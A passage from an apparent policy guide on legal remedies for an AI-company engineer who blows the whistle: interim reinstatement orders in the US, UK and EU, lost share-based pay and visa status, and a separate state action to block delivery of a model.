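A temporary court order could put the engineer back in the job while the case is pending. But the company must receive notice of the request, so the engineer cannot keep it secret from the chief executive. The order also cannot stop the company from dismissing the engineer for unrelated conduct.

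In the United Kingdom, an employee has seven days after a dismissal to apply for interim relief. If the tribunal finds that the claim is likely to succeed and the employer refuses to take the employee back, it can order the employer to keep paying them until the full hearing. An engineer in London who spends the first week hoping that the company will reconsider could miss the deadline before the customer has received the model.

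Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a complaint goes first to the Department of Labor, which can order a company to take an employee back while the dispute continues, but only after investigating and finding reasonable cause. American courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such an order. New York courts can issue injunctions against retaliation, and EU countries have to provide interim relief under their own procedures.

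A restored salary may not cover the whole loss. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in shares or similar awards. An order that covered only salary would leave out roughly half of their pay. Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the United States. Someone on an H-1B work visa usually has up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave. The guide therefore recommends temporary permission to stay for whistleblowers who have reasonable cause for their claims.

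None of these orders would stop the delivery, because they concern the engineer's job. Stopping it would require a separate case about the model. The California attorney general could use the state's unfair competition law to ask a court to block an unlawful sale, but a judge would want evidence of the violation before halting a government contract. The engineer could help by giving the attorney general the date of the training run, the names of colleagues who could confirm it, and the location of the company's records.
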